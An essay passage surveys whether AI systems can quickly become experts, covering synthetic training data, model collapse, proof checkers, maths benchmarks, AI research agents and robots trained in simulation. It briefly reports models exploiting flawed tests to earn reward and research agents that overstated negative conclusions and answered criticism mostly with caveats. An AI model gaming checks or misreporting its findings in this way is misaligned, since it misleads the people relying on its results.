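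Llama's accuracy rose from 39.5% before the extra training to 56.2% after it, and each doubling of the generated text added about the same number of points. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly less accurate. Training on paraphrases helped, but the benefit soon shrank. Without the extra training, Llama reached 60.4% when a search program found relevant passages and put them in the prompt. With both the training and the search, it reached 62.6%.

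In *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang (2026) checked a sample of 150 generated sentences. About half were matters of interpretation, and the source supported 94% of the rest. Yang also tested the method on 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses, and accuracy on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%.

It is unclear whether this counts as fast learning. A person who reads 250 words a minute could finish the original documents in about 65 hours, but would need two and a half years of nonstop reading to finish the generated text, which the model went through twice. A computer can do this within days, so the method is quick in elapsed time but very inefficient in the amount of reading it requires. The result is also modest. GPT-4 answered 86% of the questions when given the relevant document, so the trained model had absorbed only part of the material. The questions are also about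 what a text contains, so someone who could answer all of them would have a good memory of the books, which falls short of expertise as defined here.

### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph applies the same procedure to every document. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the model come up with its own ways of studying the material. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 66% of a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia, compared with about 16% after ordinary training on the same articles. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial documents, the figures were 26% and about 10%. That is a large improvement, but getting about three in four questions wrong is still far below the standard expected of a financial analyst.

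SEAL, the system in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), trains a model to get better at teaching itself. In one version, described in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), the model reads a passage, writes a list of its implications, called a "self-edit", and trains on it. In another version, the model attempts coloured-grid puzzles from the first ARC test. It produces 15 self-edits for each training puzzle, the system trains a separate copy of the model on each one, and reinforcement learning rewards the self-edits whose copies solve the puzzle. After this training, 72.5% of the model's self-edits on new puzzles led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. However, the researchers used only 19 puzzles, chosen because a small model could solve them with the right training.

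Of the examples here, SEAL comes closest to capturing the distinction between ability and potential raised in the debate over *Superintelligence*. It rewards whatever makes the model learn better, regardless of what the model already knows. But someone has to supply puzzles with known answers to calculate that reward, and a newcomer to a field may have few of them.

Some of the generated text may be unnecessary. *KItCAT* (2026) describes a method that damages the text a model reads, for example by hiding some of the words, while training it to predict the next word. Using only the original documents, this method scored 26.8 on questions about a collection of companies, while ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text scored 22.4. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Part of the benefit of rewriting a document therefore seems to come from preventing the model from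 learning only one exact wording, which damaging the text can also do.

*It's All Training* (2026), by contrast, generated a model's entire training corpus, starting from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A small model trained on this corpus could answer questions straight away. The same model trained on web pages gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then it scored more than ten points lower. The model that wrote the corpus had presumably been trained on far more than those 50,000 articles, and some of its knowledge will have passed into the text, so the result doesn't show that the articles alone contain everything a language model needs.

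### Can generated text contain anything new?

The main objection to all these methods comes from information theory. Suppose W is some fact about the world, X is a document about it, and Y is text that a machine generates from X alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that however a machine processes the document, the resulting text cannot contain more information about the world than the document did.

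If a mushroom is equally likely to be poisonous or edible, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about it. A field guide that is right about such things 90% of the time removes about 0.53 bits of that uncertainty. A machine could write a thousand essays based on the guide without removing any more, because every essay would be wrong whenever the guide was. A thousand independent tests of the mushroom, each also right 90% of the time, would practically settle the question.

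The writer of the newsletter Understanding AI made much the same point in a discussion with readers. He accepted that synthetic data might help models absorb their training data, but said that in most fields it could only summarise existing knowledge, and that new knowledge requires interaction with the external world.

One reply is that the generated text rarely comes from the document alone, because the model that writes it was trained on a large part of the internet. If M is the information that model already holds, the limit becomes I(X, M; W), which may be much higher. When GPT-4 explains how two ideas in a textbook are related, it can draw on every other textbook in its training data.

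Llama might have been learning from GPT-4 rather than from the documents, which would make EntiGraph's results less interesting. Yang tested this by having a model of about Llama's size write the passages. Llama's accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's passages, but it rose at the same rate when more text was added and eventually passed GPT-4's own closed-book score of 51.3%. A more knowledgeable model can hardly account for all of that improvement, and most of it probably came from the documents themselves.

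The other reply, from Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, concerns computation. They accept the inequality but argue that it measures the wrong thing, because it assumes a reader who can work out every consequence of a text, however much computation that takes. The axioms of geometry fit on a page, and every theorem follows from them. A book of theorems would therefore contain no information beyond the axioms for a reader with unlimited computing power, though it is extremely useful to anyone else. Similarly, AlphaZero needed thousands of processor-hours to turn the rules of chess into a program that could find good moves.

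Yang and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this might work for documents. Imagine a large number of entities, with the source directly stating how each is related to λ others on average. A model trained on the source memorises only those direct relations. EntiGraph can also follow chains. If one page links A to B and another links B to C, it can write a passage about A and C. With enough generated text, the share of all pairs that the model can learn in this way approaches

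C = (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)).

This comes to about 34% of all pairs if λ is 1.5 and about 63% if λ is 2. The source directly states only a tiny fraction of these pairs, so the machine can greatly increase what is available to learn. But no chain connects the remaining pairs, so further generation will never reach them. The limit depends on how thoroughly the source covers its subject.

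Computation does not always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the results of cellular automata, simple rules that repeatedly update a row of black and white cells. They compared three rules that took about the same amount of computation. The first produced a pattern so regular that the model mastered it almost immediately. The second produced output that looked random, and the model learned nothing. The third produced a mixture of disorder and recognisable structures, and the model kept improving.

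The reply about computation is convincing for mathematics, where theorems follow from the axioms and a checker can reject false steps. It helps much less with facts that could have been otherwise. For example, an AI system can't deduce a noun that a Kalamang grammar leaves out, so someone has to ask a speaker.

### When models train on their own output

Training on generated text can also do harm. When each model in a series trains on text from the one before, errors can build up until the output no longer resembles the original data, a problem researchers call model collapse. Rare material is especially at risk. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual disease, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass the information on to the next model.

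Errors accumulate when the original data are thrown away, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose someone estimates an average from a set of real measurements, and the estimate has an error variance of 1. They then generate an equally large set of artificial measurements around that estimate, discard the real ones and estimate again. The new estimate contains the old error plus a new one of the same size, so its variance is 2. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also describes this doubling. If they continue in this way, the hundredth estimate has a variance of 100.

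Now suppose they keep all the data and average over it each time. The hundredth set makes up a hundredth of the total, so its fresh error counts for only a hundredth as much. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the estimate gets somewhat worse but does not collapse.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found the same difference between replacing real data and adding to it. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data prevents collapse even when the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but it also constructed artificial cases in which collapse still happens quickly.

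*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this, since it reports that collapse generally persists in any mixture unless the synthetic share becomes negligible. Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. As *Position* (2025) explains, some researchers mean an error that grows without limit, while others mean any serious loss compared with training on real data. In the example above, keeping the data prevents the unlimited growth but not the loss, because 1.64 is still worse than 1.

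EntiGraph avoids the worst of this because the model consults the original document every time it writes a passage, and nobody trains a long series of models on one another's output. A system teaching itself a whole field would face a greater risk if it used its own essays as sources. It would need to keep the original literature and have some way to find its mistakes.

### What nobody wrote down

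Even a perfect reader can learn only what people have recorded. In a discussion on Understanding AI, the newsletter's author pointed out that useful information is often scattered in small pieces across an organisation or industry. One reader recalled a doctoral student who did not know that the reader's company had already made her thesis irrelevant. This is a problem of access, since a company could in principle share such material.

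Tacit knowledge is harder to obtain because the people who have it can't fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi popularised the idea in the 1950s and 1960s with the remark that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. Cyclists balance without being able to state the rule they follow, and a beginner who learned the rule from a physics book would still fall off.

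The sociologist Harry Collins found the same thing in science. In the early 1970s he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. The design was public, and the scientists were experts in closely related work. Yet Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written information alone. Those that succeeded had had contact with people who had already built one, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved between laboratories.

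Some of what the papers lacked could have been written down. For example, a certain electrical lead had to be short, but the first builders did not realise that its length mattered, so they did not mention it. Anyone who knows this can pass it on in one sentence. Some skills may be impossible to put into words, though a machine might still learn some of them from recordings, as Dreamer 4 did from players' key presses and mouse movements.

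Collins's study is old and concerns one device. A machine that had read all of physics might have guessed that the lead should be short, but it would have had to build the laser to test the guess.

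## Mathematics and programming: automatic checking in place of simulation

In mathematics, an AI system can test many of its guesses without building anything. It writes a proof, and another program goes through every step. That program is a checker, a procedure that automatically determines whether an answer is right. Programming has checkers too, because a computer can run code and compare the result with the one the programmer wanted.

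In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker plays the role that exact rules play in Go self-play. A system can attempt a problem, have its answer checked without human help, and train on the attempts that pass, so it can become better than the human examples it started from. The data-processing inequality isn't much of an obstacle here either, for the reason Finzi and colleagues gave.

Mathematics is still harder to practise than Go. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, but practising mathematics requires a supply of problems at a suitable level of difficulty. A Go player also has at most 362 moves to choose from, while a proof can introduce any number, function or point.

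### AlphaGeometry: problems from random drawings

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry on computer-generated problems. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system combines a symbolic engine with a small language model. The engine applies rules of geometry to a drawing and works out everything that follows, but it can't add anything to the drawing, and many proofs need an extra point. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and we want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint D of BC gives two smaller triangles, ABD and ACD, with the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C must be equal. The language model suggests such points, and the engine then tries again.

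To teach the model which points to add, the researchers generated solutions first and problems afterwards:

1. A program makes nearly a billion random drawings.
2. The engine deduces every fact it can about each drawing.
3. For each fact, the program traces back which parts of the drawing the proof used. If the proof used a point that the fact itself doesn't depend on, the program leaves that point out of the problem and puts it in the solution.

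This took 100,000 processors 72 hours, or about 820 years for a single processor. It produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, and 9 million of the proofs needed an extra point.

The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, none of which appeared in the generated data. AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the average gold medallist's score, while the best earlier program had solved 10. The engine alone solved 14, and it solved 18 when hand-written rules for adding points replaced the language model. Trinh and colleagues ran 250 processors in parallel for an hour and a half to give those rules as much computation as AlphaGeometry used. AlphaGeometry 2, which had a faster engine and more varied practice problems, reached gold-medal level in geometry, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026).

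AlphaGeometry is a good example of rapid learning from generated material, since it used no human proofs or problems. However, people wrote the engine's rules and the list of constructions used in the random drawings, and the system's language could express only 75% of the IMO's geometry problems. Geometry is also unusually mechanical. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that Wu's method, an older algebraic technique that involves no learning, solves 15 of the 30 problems by itself. Trinh and colleagues think their approach could work in other fields, but each would need its own engine, and building a powerful one takes deep expertise in that field.

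### AlphaProof: practice in a proof language

Lean is a general language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It shows the user what is known and what remains to be proved. The user types a command, called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or shows the new situation. Lean therefore works as an exact simulator as well as a checker.

DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem like a board game, with tactics as moves. It loses one point for every tactic, which rewards short proofs (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A network suggests tactics and estimates how many more are needed, and a tree search like AlphaZero's explores the possibilities.

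Few problems existed in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove any statement. If the translator dropped the word "positive" from a claim about positive numbers, for example, the claim might become false, and AlphaProof could practise disproving it.

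Before its main reinforcement learning stage, AlphaProof's network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a library of Lean proofs written by people. The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by searching, it can generate many variants of it, such as simpler or more general versions, and train on those. The table shows the share of problems it solved in two test sets, one from past Olympiads (without geometry) and one from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

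| Average computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first and solves about twice as many problems.

AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 IMO, which experts translated into Lean by hand. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Google's Gemini generated hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It solved three problems, including one that only five contestants solved, but failed on both combinatorics problems. Each solution took two to three days of training on variants of the problem, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems.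 With AlphaGeometry 2's solution to the geometry problem, the total was 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

Training on variants quite closely resembles the process that the argument for rapid expertise describes. Given a problem it can't solve, the system generates its own exercises and practises on them for a few days until it can. But AlphaProof had already been trained in the field when it did this. Hubert and colleagues also note that competition problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research mathematicians have to invent new ones too.

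A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 points on IMO problems within the contest's time limits, in a test OpenAI ran itself. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and three former IMO medallists graded them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for the Olympiad. But OpenAI disclosed little about the training, so it isn't clear how much automatic checking during training contributed to the result.

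### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own exercises

AlphaProof's exercises came from problems that people had written, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) a language model wrote its own. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program and records the output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 7, or work out the program from several pairs of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer each time.

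The same model also earns a reward for setting good exercises. The reward is the share of its attempts at the exercise that fail, or zero if they all fail. An exercise that it solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. This encourages the model to set exercises that it can only just solve, much as self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength.

Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program that returns its input unchanged. They trained several existing models this way and compared their average scores on standard programming and mathematics tests before and after.

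| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practiced only on programming exercises. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from a huge amount of human writing and code.

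Researchers disagree about whether such training adds new ability or brings out what the starting model could already do. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will usually fail on a single try, but with 256 tries it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Training might only make the model choose the successful approach more often. Zhao and colleagues gave every model a single try at each test question, so their scores can't distinguish this from new ability.

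Their comparison between models somewhat supports the view that training brings out existing ability. The two larger Qwen models started with almost the same average score, yet the 14-billion-parameter model gained three points more. It may have had more hidden ability to bring out, or it may just be a better learner. Llama gained little from its own exercises and only slightly more from problems that people had selected, so the weakness probably lay in the model rather than in the exercises.

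AlphaGo Zero is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability, because it started from random weights, with no skill at Go. AlphaProof also supports this. After its full training, it solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem, a level that earlier versions didn't reach even with far more search. Both systems trained for much longer than a language model typically does on exercises with a checker. Short training may mostly bring out ability a model already has, while longer training adds to it. If so, a checker alone won't quickly make a language model an expert in a field it has barely read about.

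### Mathematics in 2026

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the test, and a program checks the final answers. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, can take experts weeks to solve. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

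Epoch AI discloses in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems in the earlier test set, with their solutions. This access probably doesn't explain Astra's score. Epoch withheld the other 20 problems, and it removed only seven from the whole tier when it corrected the set. Astra missed about one problem in total, so it must have solved nearly all the ones OpenAI had not seen, unless Epoch has since shared them. GPT-5.4 Pro, an earlier OpenAI model, did better on the withheld problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others.

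Astra did much worse on open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested systems on 68 unsolved problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%). Bloom chose the 68 from 652 open problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest, so they are harder than a typical open problem. Unlike FrontierMath's problems, they also come with no assurance that anyone has found a solution.

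On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, including claimed solutions to hundreds of open questions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results came from one fixed procedure that used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, which cites Scientific American.

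The work is only partly verified. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, a day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean. Experts have to check the rest, which may take months or years for the largest claims. One of these is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question in computer science. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

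A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and whether the result is new or important. OpenAI's August release of ten results was much smaller but better checked. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten had complete Lean proofs.

### A familiar field

Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports OpenAI's claim in September that a model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. If most of the manuscripts hold up, the model produced original research in hours on problems that specialists had left open for years, which leaves little doubt that machines can produce new mathematics.

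This is much weaker evidence that a system can quickly enter an unfamiliar field. Few subjects have better records than mathematics, which has textbooks, papers, worked solutions and, in Mathlib, many proofs that a computer can check. The month of training also doesn't include the years OpenAI spent developing its methods and earlier models. Access to the literature seems to matter too. When Epoch AI compared several older systems on FrontierMath, the only one that could search the web solved 14 problems that none of the others did.

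AlphaGeometry comes closest to a newcomer, because its language model was trained on no human mathematics, but it relied on an engine that experts had programmed with the rules of the field. A better test would give a model the axioms of a newly invented branch of mathematics and a checker, then measure how long the model takes to prove theorems that specialists find difficult. Success would show that published work on a subject is unnecessary when a checker is available, but would provide little evidence about fields without one.

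### When the checker is wrong

Programmers usually test code on a limited number of cases, so wrong code can pass. Suppose a program has to recognise leap years, and the tests cover only 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, although it gets 1900 wrong. If a developer trains a model with those tests, the model gets full reward for writing that program and may learn to repeat the mistake.

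Tests can also reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real programming problems in which a system repairs existing software and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

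Even expert mathematicians make such mistakes. The June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of all its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch had earlier found two faulty Tier 4 problems for which several models should have received credit (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). Lean is far more dependable than a list of expected answers, but it can only check the statement it receives. A mistranslated problem was still useful practice for AlphaProof, but at the Olympiad a mistranslation would have led to a valid proof of the wrong statement.

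### Research without a checker

Most research questions have no automatic checker. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble a model's usual inputs. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

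Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional credits for graphics processors. They did all the engineering the research required. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

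The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, unconvincing experiments. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and, with 110 hours left, argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

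Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and found similar problems, although this agent used up its whole budget in just over two days. Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team discloses that some of its leading members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Stronger models have since appeared, so the result may be out of date.

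Even so, Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten human experts at AI research tasks where a program measures the result, such as optimising a small language model. Agents did worse on the open-ended questions. Those questions may have been harder in other ways too, but a checker would have helped to prevent most of the agents' mistakes. The agents could not tell when an idea deserved a better experiment or when a paper was good enough.

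Another AI model might be able to act as the checker. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, the agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer. It accepted none of them over fifteen rounds and noticed many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they gave too much weight to an outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could bring quick progress if an AI reviewer could judge research reliably. Their experiment can't show whether their reviewer was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

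## Robots trained in simulation

A robot's developers can tell without a reviewer whether it has dropped a cup. They also have good simulators, because the laws of motion are well known and a physics program can apply them to a virtual robot much faster than real time. Modern simulators run thousands of virtual robots at once on graphics processors.

But a physics program only approximates the real world. Training in simulation produces a policy, here a neural network that chooses the robot's next action from its sensor readings. A policy that works in simulation may fail on the real robot. Nearly every robotics project has to deal with this transfer gap, which Go programs don't have.

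### Where simulators go wrong

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, describes the gap between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps. Those involving contact between objects are among the worst. When a finger presses on an object, both surfaces deform, friction changes with speed, and the object may stick, slip and stick again. To save computation, simulators usually reduce all this to a few contact points with a simple friction rule, so a grip that holds in simulation can slip in reality.

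Delay also makes real robots behave differently from simulated ones. In most simulators a motor delivers the requested force immediately, while real motors lag and their gears have some play. A racing drone flying at 100 km/h covers more than a metre in 40 milliseconds, so even a short delay puts it somewhere the simulator did not predict. Battery voltage also drops under load, which weakens the motors just when the robot needs the most force.

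Real sensor errors are also more complicated than the ones simulators usually include. A simulator might add a random error of fixed size to every measurement, but a real depth camera has larger errors at a distance and often loses data at the edges of objects.

Developers can deal with these errors by varying the simulator's settings at random, a method called domain randomisation. In each practice attempt, friction, weight, delay and lighting take new values within some range. A policy that works in all of these simulated worlds may also work in the real one, even though none of them matches it exactly. If the policy has a memory, it can use its first few movements to estimate conditions such as friction and weight. Randomisation makes training harder and often makes the policy more cautious, since the same network has to handle both slippery and sticky surfaces.

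Developers can also measure the real machine and correct the simulator. The simplest way is to send the same commands to the real robot and the virtual one, then adjust the virtual robot's weight, friction and delay until the two move alike. If the simulator's equations leave something out, no setting will fix it, so developers train a second model to predict the remaining error. For example, if the simulator predicts that a drone will accelerate at 10 metres per second squared, but the real drone managed only 9.6 in similar conditions, the second model learns to subtract 0.4.

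### OpenAI's robot hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) relied mainly on random variation in the simulation. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn. The hard part was turning them with five robotic fingers without dropping the cube.

The OpenAI team matched the simulated hand's joints to measurements of the real hand. They matched the cube only roughly, because its 26 outer pieces press and rub against one another in ways they could not simulate accurately. To make up for this, they developed automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulated world. Periodically, the program sets one property, such as the cube's size, to the edge of its current range and tests the policy there. The range widens if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly. By the end, the simulated cube's width ranged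 from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with about 9.8 on Earth.

The researchers compared this with ranges they had chosen manually, using an easier task in which the robot hand turns a block to a series of required positions. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time.

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
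|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest and largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Each average on the real hand comes from only ten trials, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the first two policies did about equally well in simulation and very differently on the real hand, so a simulated score may be a poor predictor of real performance. An older policy that had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand averaged only 4.0 when the team retested it, presumably because they had since changed the hand and its surroundings.

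The cube test was a sequence of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, which is about as hard as a Rubik's cube can be. With a cube whose built-in sensors reported the angle of each face, the best policy completed the sequence in two of ten trials and got at least halfway in six. When it had to rely on cameras for those angles, it never finished and got halfway twice. The policy trained with hand-set ranges never got halfway, even with the sensors.

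The best policy had practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. This took several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each, while the team kept improving the simulator and the training method. The learning was slow by all three measures of speed except real trials.

The finished policy, however, adapted quickly. In simulated tests, its first flip of a new cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around four seconds. When the researchers erased its memory mid-trial, it slowed down again. They could also tell from its memory, with more than 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, although nobody had trained it to record size. Thousands of years of varied practice had taught it to adjust to an unfamiliar cube within seconds, but only in a narrow range of situations.

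### Swift and the fifty seconds of real flight

Swift, a drone built mainly at the University of Zurich, relied on correcting the simulator. In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on their drone and steer it through a series of gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe how Swift learned a 75-metre course with seven gates:

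1. The policy practised in a simulator for 100 million steps. This took 50 minutes on one workstation.
2. A policy trained in simulation flew the real course three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded the drone's true position.
3. The researchers compared these recordings with the drone's own estimates of its position and with the simulator's predictions. They built one model of the errors in the position estimates and another of the errors in the predicted acceleration. The acceleration model looks up the five most similar moments in the recordings and uses their errors.
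4. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps, which would take about ten minutes at the same speed.

Swift then raced three champions, who had each practised on the course for a week. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Eight of its ten losses followed collisions with a gate or the other drone, and in the other two it was simply slower.

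The comparison wasn't perfectly even. Swift responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and it had a motion sensor, while the pilots could not feel their drones move. But the pilots' cameras took four times as many pictures per second.

Swift is one of the best examples of rapid learning in the physical world because it trained on an hour of simulation and 50 seconds of flight. It also depended on earlier real data, since Kaufmann and colleagues had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamics to flights on the same course, and its battery and motor models to logs from real drones. The result is also narrow. Swift's vision could fail if the lighting changed, nobody had trained it to recover from a crash, and it had no information about its opponent. The human pilots were much better at coping with unfamiliar situations, which is part of expertise.

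Swift's training did not randomly vary the drone's physical properties. In simulated tests with more realistic aerodynamics or noisier position estimates, Swift completed the course, while a competing policy trained with random variation did not finish a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real measurements. When they gave the competing policies the same data about position errors, those policies improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

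Whether correcting a simulation works better than varying it may depend on the task. The errors in the drone's predicted motion were largely consistent, so a few recordings were enough to correct them. A cube slipping between rubber fingertips is much less predictable. Caution is also of little use in a drone race, while a robot hand can stop and adjust its grip.

### What a small error can cost

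A standard result in reinforcement learning, called the simulation lemma, limits how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Suppose the simulator has the right rewards, which lie between 0 and R at each step, but slightly wrong probabilities for what happens next. Its error is at most e in total variation, which means that for any possible outcome of a step, such as dropping the cube, its probability differs from the true one by at most e. The discount g, which plays the same role as γ earlier, reduces the weight of later rewards. If V is the policy's real value and V̂ its value in the simulator, then

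|V̂ − V| ≤ g e R / (1 − g)²

The term 1 − g is squared because an error can occur at every step, and each error can affect all the rewards that follow. With g at 0.99, rewards count over roughly 100 steps, so dividing by (1 − g)² multiplies the error by 10,000.

With e = 0.01, g = 0.99 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 99. The largest value any policy can have is R / (1 − g), or 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing when the simulator is off by one percentage point per step. With e = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99, which is useful. OpenAI's robot hand chose an action every 0.08 seconds, so 100 steps lasted eight seconds, or about two flips of the cube.

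The formula overstates the danger when e is large, because it can count more than the whole probability as wrong. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, worked out the exact worst case, which with correct rewards is

R / (1 − g) − R / (1 − g(1 − e)).

This gives about 49.7 for e = 0.01 and 0.98 for e = 0.0001. A simple example reaches the limit. A robot earns one point for every step it stays upright and nothing after it falls. In the simulator it never falls, so the policy is worth 100. The real robot has a 1% chance of falling at each step, so the same policy is worth about 50.3. A tester who watched the real robot for ten steps would probably not see it fall.

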